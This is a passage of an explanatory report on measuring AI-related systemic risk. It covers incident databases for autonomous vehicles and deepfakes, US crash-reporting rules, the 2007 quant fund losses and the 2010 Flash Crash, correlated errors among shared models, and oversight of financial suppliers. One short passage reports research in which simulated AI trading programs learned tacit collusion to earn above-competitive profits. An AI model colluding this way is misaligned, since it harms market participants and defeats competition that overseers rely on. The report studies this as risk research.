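The crash rate has halved, but the database shows three times as many incidents. Dividing the number of incidents by the miles driven gives one per million miles in both years, which removes the apparent increase but still hides the improvement. To see the improvement, someone would also have to know that journalists had covered a larger share of the crashes.

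### From news reports to phases

Abraham and colleagues borrowed their method from public health, where officials have long worked with late and incomplete disease counts. They took 75 vehicle incidents dated from July 2014 to February 2025 from the AI Incident Database and tried to correct for each distortion in turn.

The researchers first adjusted for reporting delays, which averaged 170 days and make incident counts for the latest months too low. They used nowcasting, which estimates the eventual count for a recent month from the reports received so far. If a database usually receives a quarter of a month's incidents by the end of that month, two reports by then suggest a total of about eight incidents. The researchers worked out the typical delays from older cases and used them to adjust the counts for the last six months.

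Next, they adjusted for exposure by dividing the counts by the miles that companies had reported to California. The mileage data covered only December 2020 to November 2024, so the researchers had to use raw counts for earlier years.

The third correction was for media attention. A regression estimates how much the count rises with Google searches for the subject, and the researchers can then remove that increase. They did this for deepfakes but not for vehicles, because they judged that bursts of coverage after a fatal crash were too short to bias the record.

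Finally, they looked for change points, which are dates when the average level of a series shifts. Their algorithm compares different ways of cutting the series into segments and chooses the one with the lowest cost:

```
cost = sum of squared distances from each segment's average
       + 2.43 × number of change points
```

Without the penalty of 2.43, the algorithm could make every month its own segment. The researchers chose this penalty for the vehicle data by how well the change points lined up with known events, so a match between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

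They also gave each month one of six phases, based on how its level compared with the long-run average and whether the three-month trend was rising:

| Phase | What it means | Share of the 128 months |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove there was none | 57% |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic, at a very low rate | 0% |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the system | 13% |
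| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level | 10% |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm | 20% |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work | 0% |

The phases are meant to guide regulators. Officials might only monitor a rare type of incident but immediately investigate one that is increasing rapidly.

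For vehicles, however, the labels depend heavily on how they are calculated. The database averaged 0.6 vehicle incidents a month, so a month with a single incident was above average and could never count as "rare". Moving one threshold to half a standard deviation above the average switched 26 months, a fifth of the series, between "endemic and unmitigated" and "endemic and mitigated".

### The comparison with California's records

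The researchers applied the same rules to California's collision reports and compared the results. By their count, the two records overlapped for 85 months, although the dates they give (January 2019 to February 2025) span only 74. The database listed between zero and four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions in a month.

The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Shifting the news-based series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, still not statistically significant.

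The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Some agreement would happen by luck, just as two people who labelled the months at random would sometimes choose the same label. Given how often each phase appeared in each record, chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the records achieved:

```
kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)
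      = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097)
      = 0.062
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.062 is very poor. The phases could not match in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incidents in those months while California had at least one collision in every month. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months, which is still too unreliable for a regulator to act on.

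The change points also differed:

| Record | Change points |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |
| California collision reports | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

The most telling failure involved the robotaxi company Cruise, which paused its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In California's records, Cruise's collisions fell to nearly zero, from six to eight a month. In the AI Incident Database, vehicle incidents were higher on average in the six months after the pause than in the six months before, as journalists covered the story. The increase was not statistically significant, but a useful monitor should show a fall when a large fleet leaves the road. The episode also casts doubt on the decision not to adjust the vehicle data for media attention.

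The comparison was somewhat unfair to the database, because some of the mismatch reflects different coverage. The database's 75 incidents included crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under a human driver's supervision, which would not be expected to appear in California's reports on autonomous testing. Still, Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the study, helped to develop the database, so the study is unlikely to be biased against it.

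Abraham and colleagues also calculated news-reported incidents per million miles. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was flat while the rate fell. They conclude that increased driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. Their explanation is plausible, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate had no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time.

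### Could experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics cannot determine the phase from news reports alone, but that a panel of experts could by combining the reports with knowledge of the industry. To demonstrate this, they set aside the Tesla incidents and focused on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so risk depends mainly on how much the cars drive. From the incident reports they identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and the Cruise accident of October 2023.

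This is a reasonable history of the industry but a weak test of expert panels, because the researchers read the reports themselves instead of convening a panel. They did so years after most of the events, when everyone in the field knew what had happened to Cruise. The change points in California's records nearest to the two Cruise events are December 2021 and August 2023, so the Cruise dates were six months and two months late. The researchers also removed irrelevant incidents for the expert reading but not for the statistical analysis, which might have done better with the same filtering.

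The assumption about safety is a more serious problem. Experts who assume that cars do not become more dangerous cannot detect a software update that makes every car in a fleet less safe. A panel looking for systemic risk would need to find this kind of shared fault. The researchers acknowledge that their reasoning identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

In a convincing test, several panels would assign a phase each month using only the reports available by then, and record their answers before seeing the official data. The test would also need to cover more than one sector. Self-driving cars may be unusually easy for experts to assess, because a few well-known companies operate them in a few cities.

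### Deepfakes, where there is nothing to check against

The same study applied its method to deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), using 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody keeps an official record of deepfakes or knows how many people make them, so the researchers used GitHub stars as a substitute for exposure. GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The researchers counted stars for eight deepfake tools and halved each star's weight after two years, since old tools fall out of use.

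Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After the adjustments for exposure and media attention, the signal shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. If the method had really detected the change a year before the raw counts surged, that would be a valuable early warning.

But the algorithm found that date using data up to September 2025, so the result does not show that anyone could have found it in March 2022. The date also depends on the settings. With a lower penalty, the algorithm cuts the series into five segments instead of three, and the main jump moves to January 2023. The researchers found a low level followed by a high one under nearly all the settings they tried, which supports the claim of a change much more than the claim of a year's lead.

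GitHub stars are also a poor measure of use, because someone can star a tool without ever running it, or make thousands of deepfakes with it without starring it. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any of the five segments, yet the adjusted signal fell back to about its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or stars had simply grown faster than recorded incidents, which nobody can determine without an independent record.

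The public wants such verdicts anyway. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported the claim as a study's finding.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues take a more cautious approach. They treat incident databases as a minimum and look for better figures elsewhere. An analyst first writes a precise question that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm (H) and exposure (E) for two periods, using direct measurements if possible and indirect data or experts' estimates if not. If none of these is good enough, the answer is "unclassifiable".

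The change in harm per unit of exposure is:

```
change = ln(H₂ / H₁) − ln(E₂ / E₁)
```

A positive result means that each use has become more harmful, and a negative one that it has become less so. Combined with the direction of exposure, this gives four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

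Because the estimates are uncertain, a program draws many possible values for each one and calculates how often each category comes up. The label "mitigating" can be misleading, since total harm may still be growing.

The study used federal reports of 537 self-driving vehicle crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimates of 57 million miles driven in the first year and 187 million in the second. Crashes grew by a factor of 1.90 and miles by a factor of 3.28, so the formula gives ln(1.90) − ln(3.28) = −0.55. The crash rate therefore fell to 0.58 times its 2024 level, from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The program calculated a 91% probability of "mitigating."

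That figure probably overstates the certainty of the result. The industry's mileage totals end in May 2025, so the researchers extrapolated from milestones that Waymo had announced and from its estimated share of all miles, which they put at 49% or 68% depending on the source. From 16 June 2025, the federal government also required companies to report fewer crashes, and the calculation does not account for this. If the rate had stayed at 9.4, the 2025 mileage would have produced about 1,760 crashes. To explain the whole decline, the new rules would have had to remove about 740 of these from the reports in six and a half months. This seems unlikely, but the rules could explain part of the decline.

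Mengesha and colleagues examined five questions and could classify only two, the one on autonomous vehicles and one on chatbots' replies to users who were considering suicide or self-harm. They estimated that conversations with such users rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a harmful reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. They gave the classification "mitigating" a probability of only 59%, and their estimates assume that OpenAI's figures apply to every company's chatbots.

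The researchers could not classify deepfake investment scams, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, or wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. For scams, they had data on complaints but could not estimate how many attempts people had received, because criminals do not report failed attempts. Leaving the risk unclassified seems wiser here than relying on GitHub stars, and regulators can see from the gap which data to collect.

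### What US vehicle rules now collect

The federal crash reports come from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021. It applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators, and covers both self-driving systems and driver assistance that steers and controls speed under a human's supervision. The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current requirements:

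| Crash | Self-driving system | Driver assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, someone taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Yes | Yes | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Yes | No | 5 days |
| Less serious damage, if it exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Yes | No | 15th of the next month |

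Before June 2025, companies had to report every crash of a self-driving system, and the most serious ones within a day. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency often did not follow up for several days, so the one-day deadline was not worth the burden. The agency also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. These changes are sensible ways to reduce reporting work, but they make the totals from before and after hard to compare.

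NHTSA's crash reporting order is much better than a news-based database, since companies have to report a crash even if no journalist notices it. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version did not meaningfully address underreporting by companies. In response to such concerns, NHTSA says it checks police reports, media reports and consumer complaints for unreported crashes.

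The larger gap is that the order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive. NHTSA describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and has declined to add mileage, which it can request when it investigates a particular company. It also declined to collect reports of near misses because of the extra burden. Neither omission matters much for investigating an individual crash, but without this information, NHTSA's monthly public data cannot show whether one company's cars crash more often per mile than another's, or whether a whole fleet became worse after an update.

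The rules may change again. NHTSA had planned to propose a permanent version of the order before it was due to expire in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In May 2026 it was still planning to do so and was seeking approval to continue the existing reports for three years. The Office of Management and Budget lists another planned rule for assessing how self-driving systems perform, which would include measures to predict and track safety outcomes. In July 2026 the government was working on requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

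California goes further under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, with monthly and quarterly reports that cover miles travelled, system failures, stuck vehicles and braking events, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Hard braking could serve as a rough measure of near misses, because a car that detects a pedestrian late and stops just in time has no crash to report. Like other leading indicators, it is ambiguous, because a car may also brake hard when another driver cuts in front of it.

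## Financial markets: similar models and shared suppliers

Financial markets collect far more data than California requires from self-driving cars. Exchanges log every order and trade, usually to a fraction of a second. Yet automated trading disrupted US markets in August 2007 and again on 6 May 2010, and no firm could have worked out how from its own records. The 2007 disruption came from firms using similar strategies, and the 2010 one came from different programs reacting to one another. Those programs were much simpler than today's AI, but people worry about the same two problems with AI.

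### August 2007: the same shares in many funds

The hedge funds at the centre of the 2007 losses used computer models to rank shares, for instance by a company's book value relative to its share price. They bought the shares that ranked high and sold short those that ranked low, borrowing them and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the whole market fell, profits on the short positions would roughly offset losses on the rest, so the funds looked well protected. They also borrowed heavily. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, describe positions of four to ten times a fund's own capital as quite common.

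Khandani and Lo think the losses came from a chain of forced sales:

1. One or more large funds had to get rid of a portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages.
2. They sold the shares they owned, which pushed those prices down, and bought back the shares they had sold short, which pushed those prices up.
3. Other funds had chosen similar shares, so they lost money on both sides at once.
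4. Some of these funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction and caused more losses.
5. From 8 August, short-term traders who normally buy what others are rushing to sell also pulled back, so each sale moved prices more.

Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week, according to press reports at the time. Prices reversed direction on Friday 10 August, and by the close on Monday, Khandani and Lo's five model portfolios were all within 2% of their values on the morning of 8 August. Funds therefore recovered most of their losses unless they had to sell.

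The funds' own risk models gave little warning. The analyst Rothman wrote soon afterwards that they had understated the risk because nobody had calibrated them for quantitative funds "becoming our own asset class". A fund could measure how the prices of the shares it held had moved in the past, but not how many other funds held the same shares. Khandani and Lo consider it possible that several managers started the crisis by prudently reducing their borrowing, without realising how many others had the same positions.

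### An average that looked healthy

Each fund knew its own positions, and the banks that lent to the funds knew about their own clients. Khandani and Lo, who had neither the funds' records nor the banks', used the public record of about 805 million trades over 63 days. It includes the price, size and time of each trade, but not who traded.

To find the forced selling in this record, they simulated a simple strategy. Every five minutes it buys the shares that have just done worst, sells short those that have just done best, and holds them for five minutes. It makes money when prices bounce back, as they usually do, and loses when somebody keeps selling and prices keep moving the same way. These are its average returns per five minutes, in hundredths of a percent:

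| Date in 2007 | All shares | Shares at the extremes of earnings momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| 1 August | 5.06 | −2.27 |
| 3 August | 4.28 | 2.72 |
| 6 August | −1.30 | −8.11 |
| 8 August | −18.69 | −20.08 |
| 9 August | −9.82 | −11.08 |
| 14 August | 5.39 | 5.39 |

Such funds commonly used earnings momentum, a measure of recent change in a company's earnings, to pick shares. On 1 August the strategy lost money on the shares with the highest and lowest earnings momentum because of a burst of selling between about 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., although its figure for all shares rose that day. An observer had to look at the right subgroup to see the problem, as with the two hospitals whose numbers cancelled out.

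Another possible sign appeared in late July. Khandani and Lo's calculations imply that a given trade moved a share's price about one and a half times as much on 26 July as on 2 July. In dollar terms, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved the price as much as a trade of about $353,000 had on 2 July, but that gap is so large because their formula uses the logarithm of the trade's size. The change came 11 days before the main losses began, and anyone with the public trade data could have calculated it.

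It is unclear whether anyone would have recognised the signs as a warning at the time. Khandani and Lo chose their measures after the event, and they do not report how often the same signs appear without a crisis following. After the burst on 1 August, the strategy made money again for two days. Goldman Sachs's asset management arm concluded at the time that there might not have been any obvious early warning signs.

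Rothman had the general explanation by 9 August, while the losses were still happening. Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed their version in a 20 September draft of their earlier paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*. Their minute-by-minute account took until November 2008, 15 months after the event, and they still call it speculative. They first wrote that some of the professionals involved knew what had happened, but withdrew this in the later paper because those professionals "may not have been fully aware" of what was happening around them.

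### 6 May 2010: programs that reacted to one another

The crash of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, took about 36 minutes. It started in E-mini futures, which are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the sequence of events from the official report by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

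| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 pm | High-frequency traders and others bought at first, but the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the price fell 5.1% |
| The same minutes | Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market |
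| 2:45:28 pm | Buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumed, and the futures price soon began to recover |
| 3:08 pm | The futures price was almost back to where it had been before the drop |

The selling program aimed for 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It would try to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 2,700 after a minute in which 30,000 were. This rule is sensible as long as heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had begun to pass the same contracts back and forth, so volume no longer measured demand, and the program could not detect this. In 14 seconds just before the pause, these traders traded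 over 27,000 contracts while buying only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

Kirilenko and colleagues used futures market data that identified the account behind every trade. They conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders worsened it by taking the last contracts available at a given price just ahead of slower traders. The researchers could not estimate how much this costs other traders, because the CFTC later cut off academics' access to the data.

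The selling program did what its owner had set it to do, and the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, as their risk limits presumably required. Unlike in 2007, a list of firms with the same model would not have helped, because the programs differed from one another. An investigator had to see the orders from all of them in sequence.

Regulators took nearly five months to publish their final findings on the flash crash of 6 May 2010. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September. The preliminary report alone drew on data about more than 19 billion shares, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). Besides the amount of data, regulators had to deal with separate records kept by the stock exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, and Thomases, in *A Step in the Right Direction*,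 describes dozens of regulators sifting through data that did not match and was sometimes wrong or inaccessible.

### The consolidated audit trail

The SEC's remedy was a single record of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Rule 613, described in the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), requires the exchanges and FINRA to track every order across all markets from creation to execution or cancellation. They told the SEC they had finished the system in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the CAT is now the only source that gives regulators information on individual orders across markets.

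The CAT should make reconstructing a stock market crash much quicker, but it was not built to stop one. Firms have until 8 am the next day to report their orders, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rule to Require Consolidated Audit Trail for Markets*, whereas the 2010 Flash Crash was over in 36 minutes. The CAT covers shares and options but not futures, so investigators would still have to combine it with the CFTC's data to follow a crash that started in futures, as the 2010 one did.

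The Consolidated Audit Trail would help somewhat in a repeat of the 2007 quant fund sell-off, because an analyst could see which accounts were selling the same shares at the same time. But the SEC has let the exchanges remove customers' names, including those of legal entities such as funds, because of privacy concerns. Regulators who want to identify the account holders have to use an older system of requests to brokers. Rule 613 also doesn't require firms to report which model or supplier was behind an order. EU rules come closer, because since 2018 they have required firms to report a code for the algorithm that made a trading decision. However, each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms that use the same supplier's algorithm will report it under different ones.

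The CAT has also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, partly because trading had grown sharply. Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 in November 2026. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC would take over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it, and firms would go on reporting substantially the same data. Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for it. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

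The industry pays for the system now, so it is unsurprising that Nasdaq, Citadel and other large firms support public funding. A single owner may well run the system better than a committee of 29. But a publicly funded record would depend on Congress continuing to fund it, and the case for doing so is weakest in the years between crashes.

### Twenty banks and one model

Trading at least leaves a trail of orders. When banks use models to decide whom to lend to, the errors are slower and there is no shared record. Suppose 20 banks each have a credit model with a 1% chance of a serious error in any month. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same month is:

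```
P(10 or more) = sum over k = 10 ... 20 of  C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k)
              ≈ 184,756 × 0.01^10 × 0.99^10
              ≈ 2 × 10^−15
```

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of 20. The first term, with k = 10, makes up nearly all of the total. If all 20 banks use the same model, and any failure affects all of them at once, the chance is 1%.

| | Independent models | One shared model |
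|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank has an error this month | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of errors per month across all 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one bank has an error this month | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more have one this month | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 1% |
| Chance of five years with no error at any bank | 6 in a million | 55% |

Each bank has the same error rate in both cases, so no bank can tell from its own record which case it is in. Adding up the banks' averages does not help either. A supervisor could see that the errors coincide only by comparing their dates.

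Even that may come too late, because a shared model has a better than even chance of causing no errors at any bank for five years. With independent models, the supervisor would expect about 12 errors over the same period, scattered among the banks. Sharing a model is more dangerous but usually produces the cleaner record, so a supervisor who did not already know the true error rate could easily conclude that the model was excellent.

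This matters even if the banks' systems overlap only partly. Suppose a common fault hits all 20 banks with a chance of 0.1% a month, or once in 83 years on average. Their other errors are independent and slightly rarer than before, so each bank's total chance of error is still 1% a month. The correlation between any two banks' errors is then only about 0.1, but the chance of ten or more failing together is 0.1%, some 600 billion times as high as with full independence.

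A supervisor needs to look for the correlation before failures like these occur, either by finding out which banks depend on the same model or by giving different models the same cases and checking whether they make the same mistakes.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same algorithm or on very similar ones. In a 2021 paper, *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them would have used alone. This is partly because a second firm's independent judgment can correct the first firm's mistakes.

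Buying models from different suppliers may do little to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures.

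Some of this agreement may be harmless. Some test questions have wrong official answers, so two models that both answer correctly would count as making the same mistake. This could matter most for the best models, which make few real errors. But the study also found correlated errors in screening job applicants, a task much closer to how a bank might use such a model.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied commercial systems across 11 datasets of text, images and speech. They found some people whom every available system misclassified. When a system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. In lending, the equivalent would be an applicant whom every bank wrongly rejects. Each bank could truthfully report that its model had become more accurate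 while still rejecting this applicant.

### Trading experiments that cut against herding

The evidence on AI traders is more mixed. In a 2025 paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve repeated classic experiments on herding, the tendency to follow other traders, with language models in place of people. They report that the models relied mostly on their own private information and followed the crowd less than humans do, which could mean fewer bubbles. However, the researchers could induce the models to herd when herding was rational by explicitly telling them to maximise profit.

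This counts against the simplest scenario, in which AI traders all follow one another, but much less against a repeat of 2007. The funds did not need to copy each other then, because their models had separately led them to similar shares. AI traders that ignore the crowd could still end up in the same situation if they read the same news with the same model. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira simulated a market of language-model traders and warned that similar instructions could lead them to behave alike.

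In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a different kind of common behaviour in simulated trading programs that learned by trial and error. The programs came to earn more than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication, in some cases because they had all learned in the same biased way. None of these experiments measured how often such behaviour occurs in real markets, where firms add their own data, limits and human traders.

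### What supervisors watch

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, has gone furthest in listing what to measure. In 2024 it identified AI's main risks to financial stability as dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyberattacks, and weaknesses in models and data. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, proposed indicators for tracking these risks. The indicators for supplier dependence cover how critical a service is to the firms that use it, how concentrated the supply is, and how easily firms could switch.

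The FSB acknowledges that authorities can measure little of this. It says most monitoring is at an early stage, and it lists data gaps and the lack of common definitions among the obstacles. If one country's survey counts every spreadsheet with a statistical model as AI and another's counts only language models, authorities can't meaningfully combine the results.

Supplier concentration is easier to measure than correlated errors. A supervisor can count how many banks buy from one supplier, but Kim's results suggest that banks with different suppliers may have correlated errors too. Measuring that correlation would require testing the models on the same cases, which a survey of adoption can't do.

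In December 2025, an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. The paper lists "model uniformity" among the features of AI that could make a crisis worse, along with speed, opacity and excessive trust. Many of its proposals adapt existing supervisory tools, such as trading halts and requirements for banks to hold capital and cash. It also suggests labels disclosing the use of AI in financial products.

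In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risks and misprice loans in the same way. The UK's surveys of financial firms give some idea of how concentrated the supply is. In 2024, the top three model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, and the top three cloud suppliers made up 73% of the cloud suppliers named.

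### Rules for critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and give it to the authorities. The registers help European supervisors see which firms rely on which suppliers and decide which suppliers are critical to the sector. Supervisors can then inspect those critical suppliers, make recommendations and fine them if they refuse to cooperate.

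The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies on it, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and data companies such as Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that reaches a language model through a cloud company may be covered indirectly, but its register is likely to describe the contract with the cloud company, which doesn't show which version of the model was running on a given day. The registers would help a supervisor find the banks affected when a large supplier stops working, but would help much less if the supplier kept working and its model began to give bad answers.

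The UK has a similar regime, under which the Treasury designates critical suppliers on the regulators' advice. Designated suppliers must test their resilience and report serious incidents to the regulators and to the firms they serve. The rules took effect in January 2025. When the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in finance a year later, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The committee urged it to do so and called for AI-specific stress tests.

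### Is existing supervision enough?

Many regulators think they already have most of the powers they need. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. Banks have to test their models, hold capital against losses and plan for the failure of a supplier, whatever technology they use.

The Flash Crash supports this view. The futures exchange's safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised soon after trading resumed. The safeguard did not depend on identifying the seller or understanding anyone's algorithm. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses and think that crashes of this kind probably do little lasting damage to how markets work. Hacker and colleagues include potentially irreversible harm among their criteria for systemic risk, but most prices on 6 May 2010 had recovered within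 the hour. A regulator with a limited budget could reasonably fund safeguards that work against any cause before trying to catalogue every model.

A trading pause works because trading can stop and start again. A five-second halt can't undo two years of a bank's bad lending, and by the time the borrowers default, the other banks using the same model will have made similar loans. Pauses might not have helped in August 2007 either, when losses built up over days and came from funds that needed to sell.

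Capital protects better against slow losses, and it also works without anyone knowing the cause, but it is hard to decide how much is enough. If a supervisor sets each bank's requirement from that bank's own record, the 20 banks with independent models and the 20 with a shared one will hold the same amount. Yet if one bank with an independent model gets into trouble, the other 19 could lend to it or take over its customers, whereas the banks that share a model would all be in trouble at the same time.

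Supervisors can use stress tests to assess large banks together. They give every bank the same hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession, and add up the losses. They could also test a scenario in which a widely used model has been underestimating defaults by a third at every bank that relies on it. The arithmetic would be no harder than for a recession, but supervisors would first need to know which banks use the model, and for which loans.

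## The power grid: statistical warnings before a collapse

A stress test starts from a scenario that somebody has thought of, but some researchers hope to detect an approaching collapse without knowing its cause, from changes in how a system fluctuates beforehand. Such a signal would be valuable for AI because far more people can record how a model behaves than can inspect its internals. The electricity grid is a good place to test the idea. Its phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that record voltage and current with precise time stamps, typically take 30 or 50 readings a second, and engineers investigate large blackouts in detail. AI did not cause the blackouts of 1996, 2003 and 2025, but they show how useful a warning is to control-room staff.

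### Critical slowing down

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system does not return to its previous state. According to the theory of critical slowing down, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. Similarly, as a bowl becomes shallower, each nudge sends a marble inside it farther, and the marble takes longer to roll back. Once the bowl is flat, the marble does not roll back at all. As Hines (2016) points out, random events such as changes in wind and solar power constantly disturb a power grid, so nobody has to nudge it on purpose to see how it recovers.

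The simplest model of this has one line:

```
x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + noise
```

Here x is the system's distance from its normal level, and φ (phi) is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. As the system approaches the tipping point, φ approaches 1. If conditions are steady, x has the same variance V at every step. The noise is independent of x, so their variances add up:

```
V = φ² × V + noise variance
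V = noise variance / (1 − φ²)
```

| φ | Steps until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The two usual warning signals are rising variance and rising autocorrelation. Autocorrelation is the correlation between each reading and the next, and in this model it equals φ. Researchers look for both signals because variance also rises when the noise gets stronger, for example when a grid adds wind farms, even if the grid recovers as quickly as before.

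Both signals arrive late, because analysts have to calculate them over a window of past readings. Suppose φ jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. Thirty seconds later, three quarters of the readings in a two-minute window still date from before the jump, so the calculated variance is about 2.3 times the noise variance instead of the true 5.3 times. A shorter window reacts faster, but its results vary more by chance.

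Generators in one region of a grid can also speed up and slow down against those in another, so that power surges back and forth between the regions. Engineers call this an inter-area oscillation and use its damping ratio to measure how quickly it dies away. Many grid operators try to keep the ratio above 5%, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). At 5%, an oscillation that repeats every five seconds halves in about 11 seconds. At 1%, halving takes 55 seconds, and below zero the oscillation grows. A falling damping ratio is therefore how critical slowing down appears in an oscillating system.

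### 1996: three minutes, in hindsight

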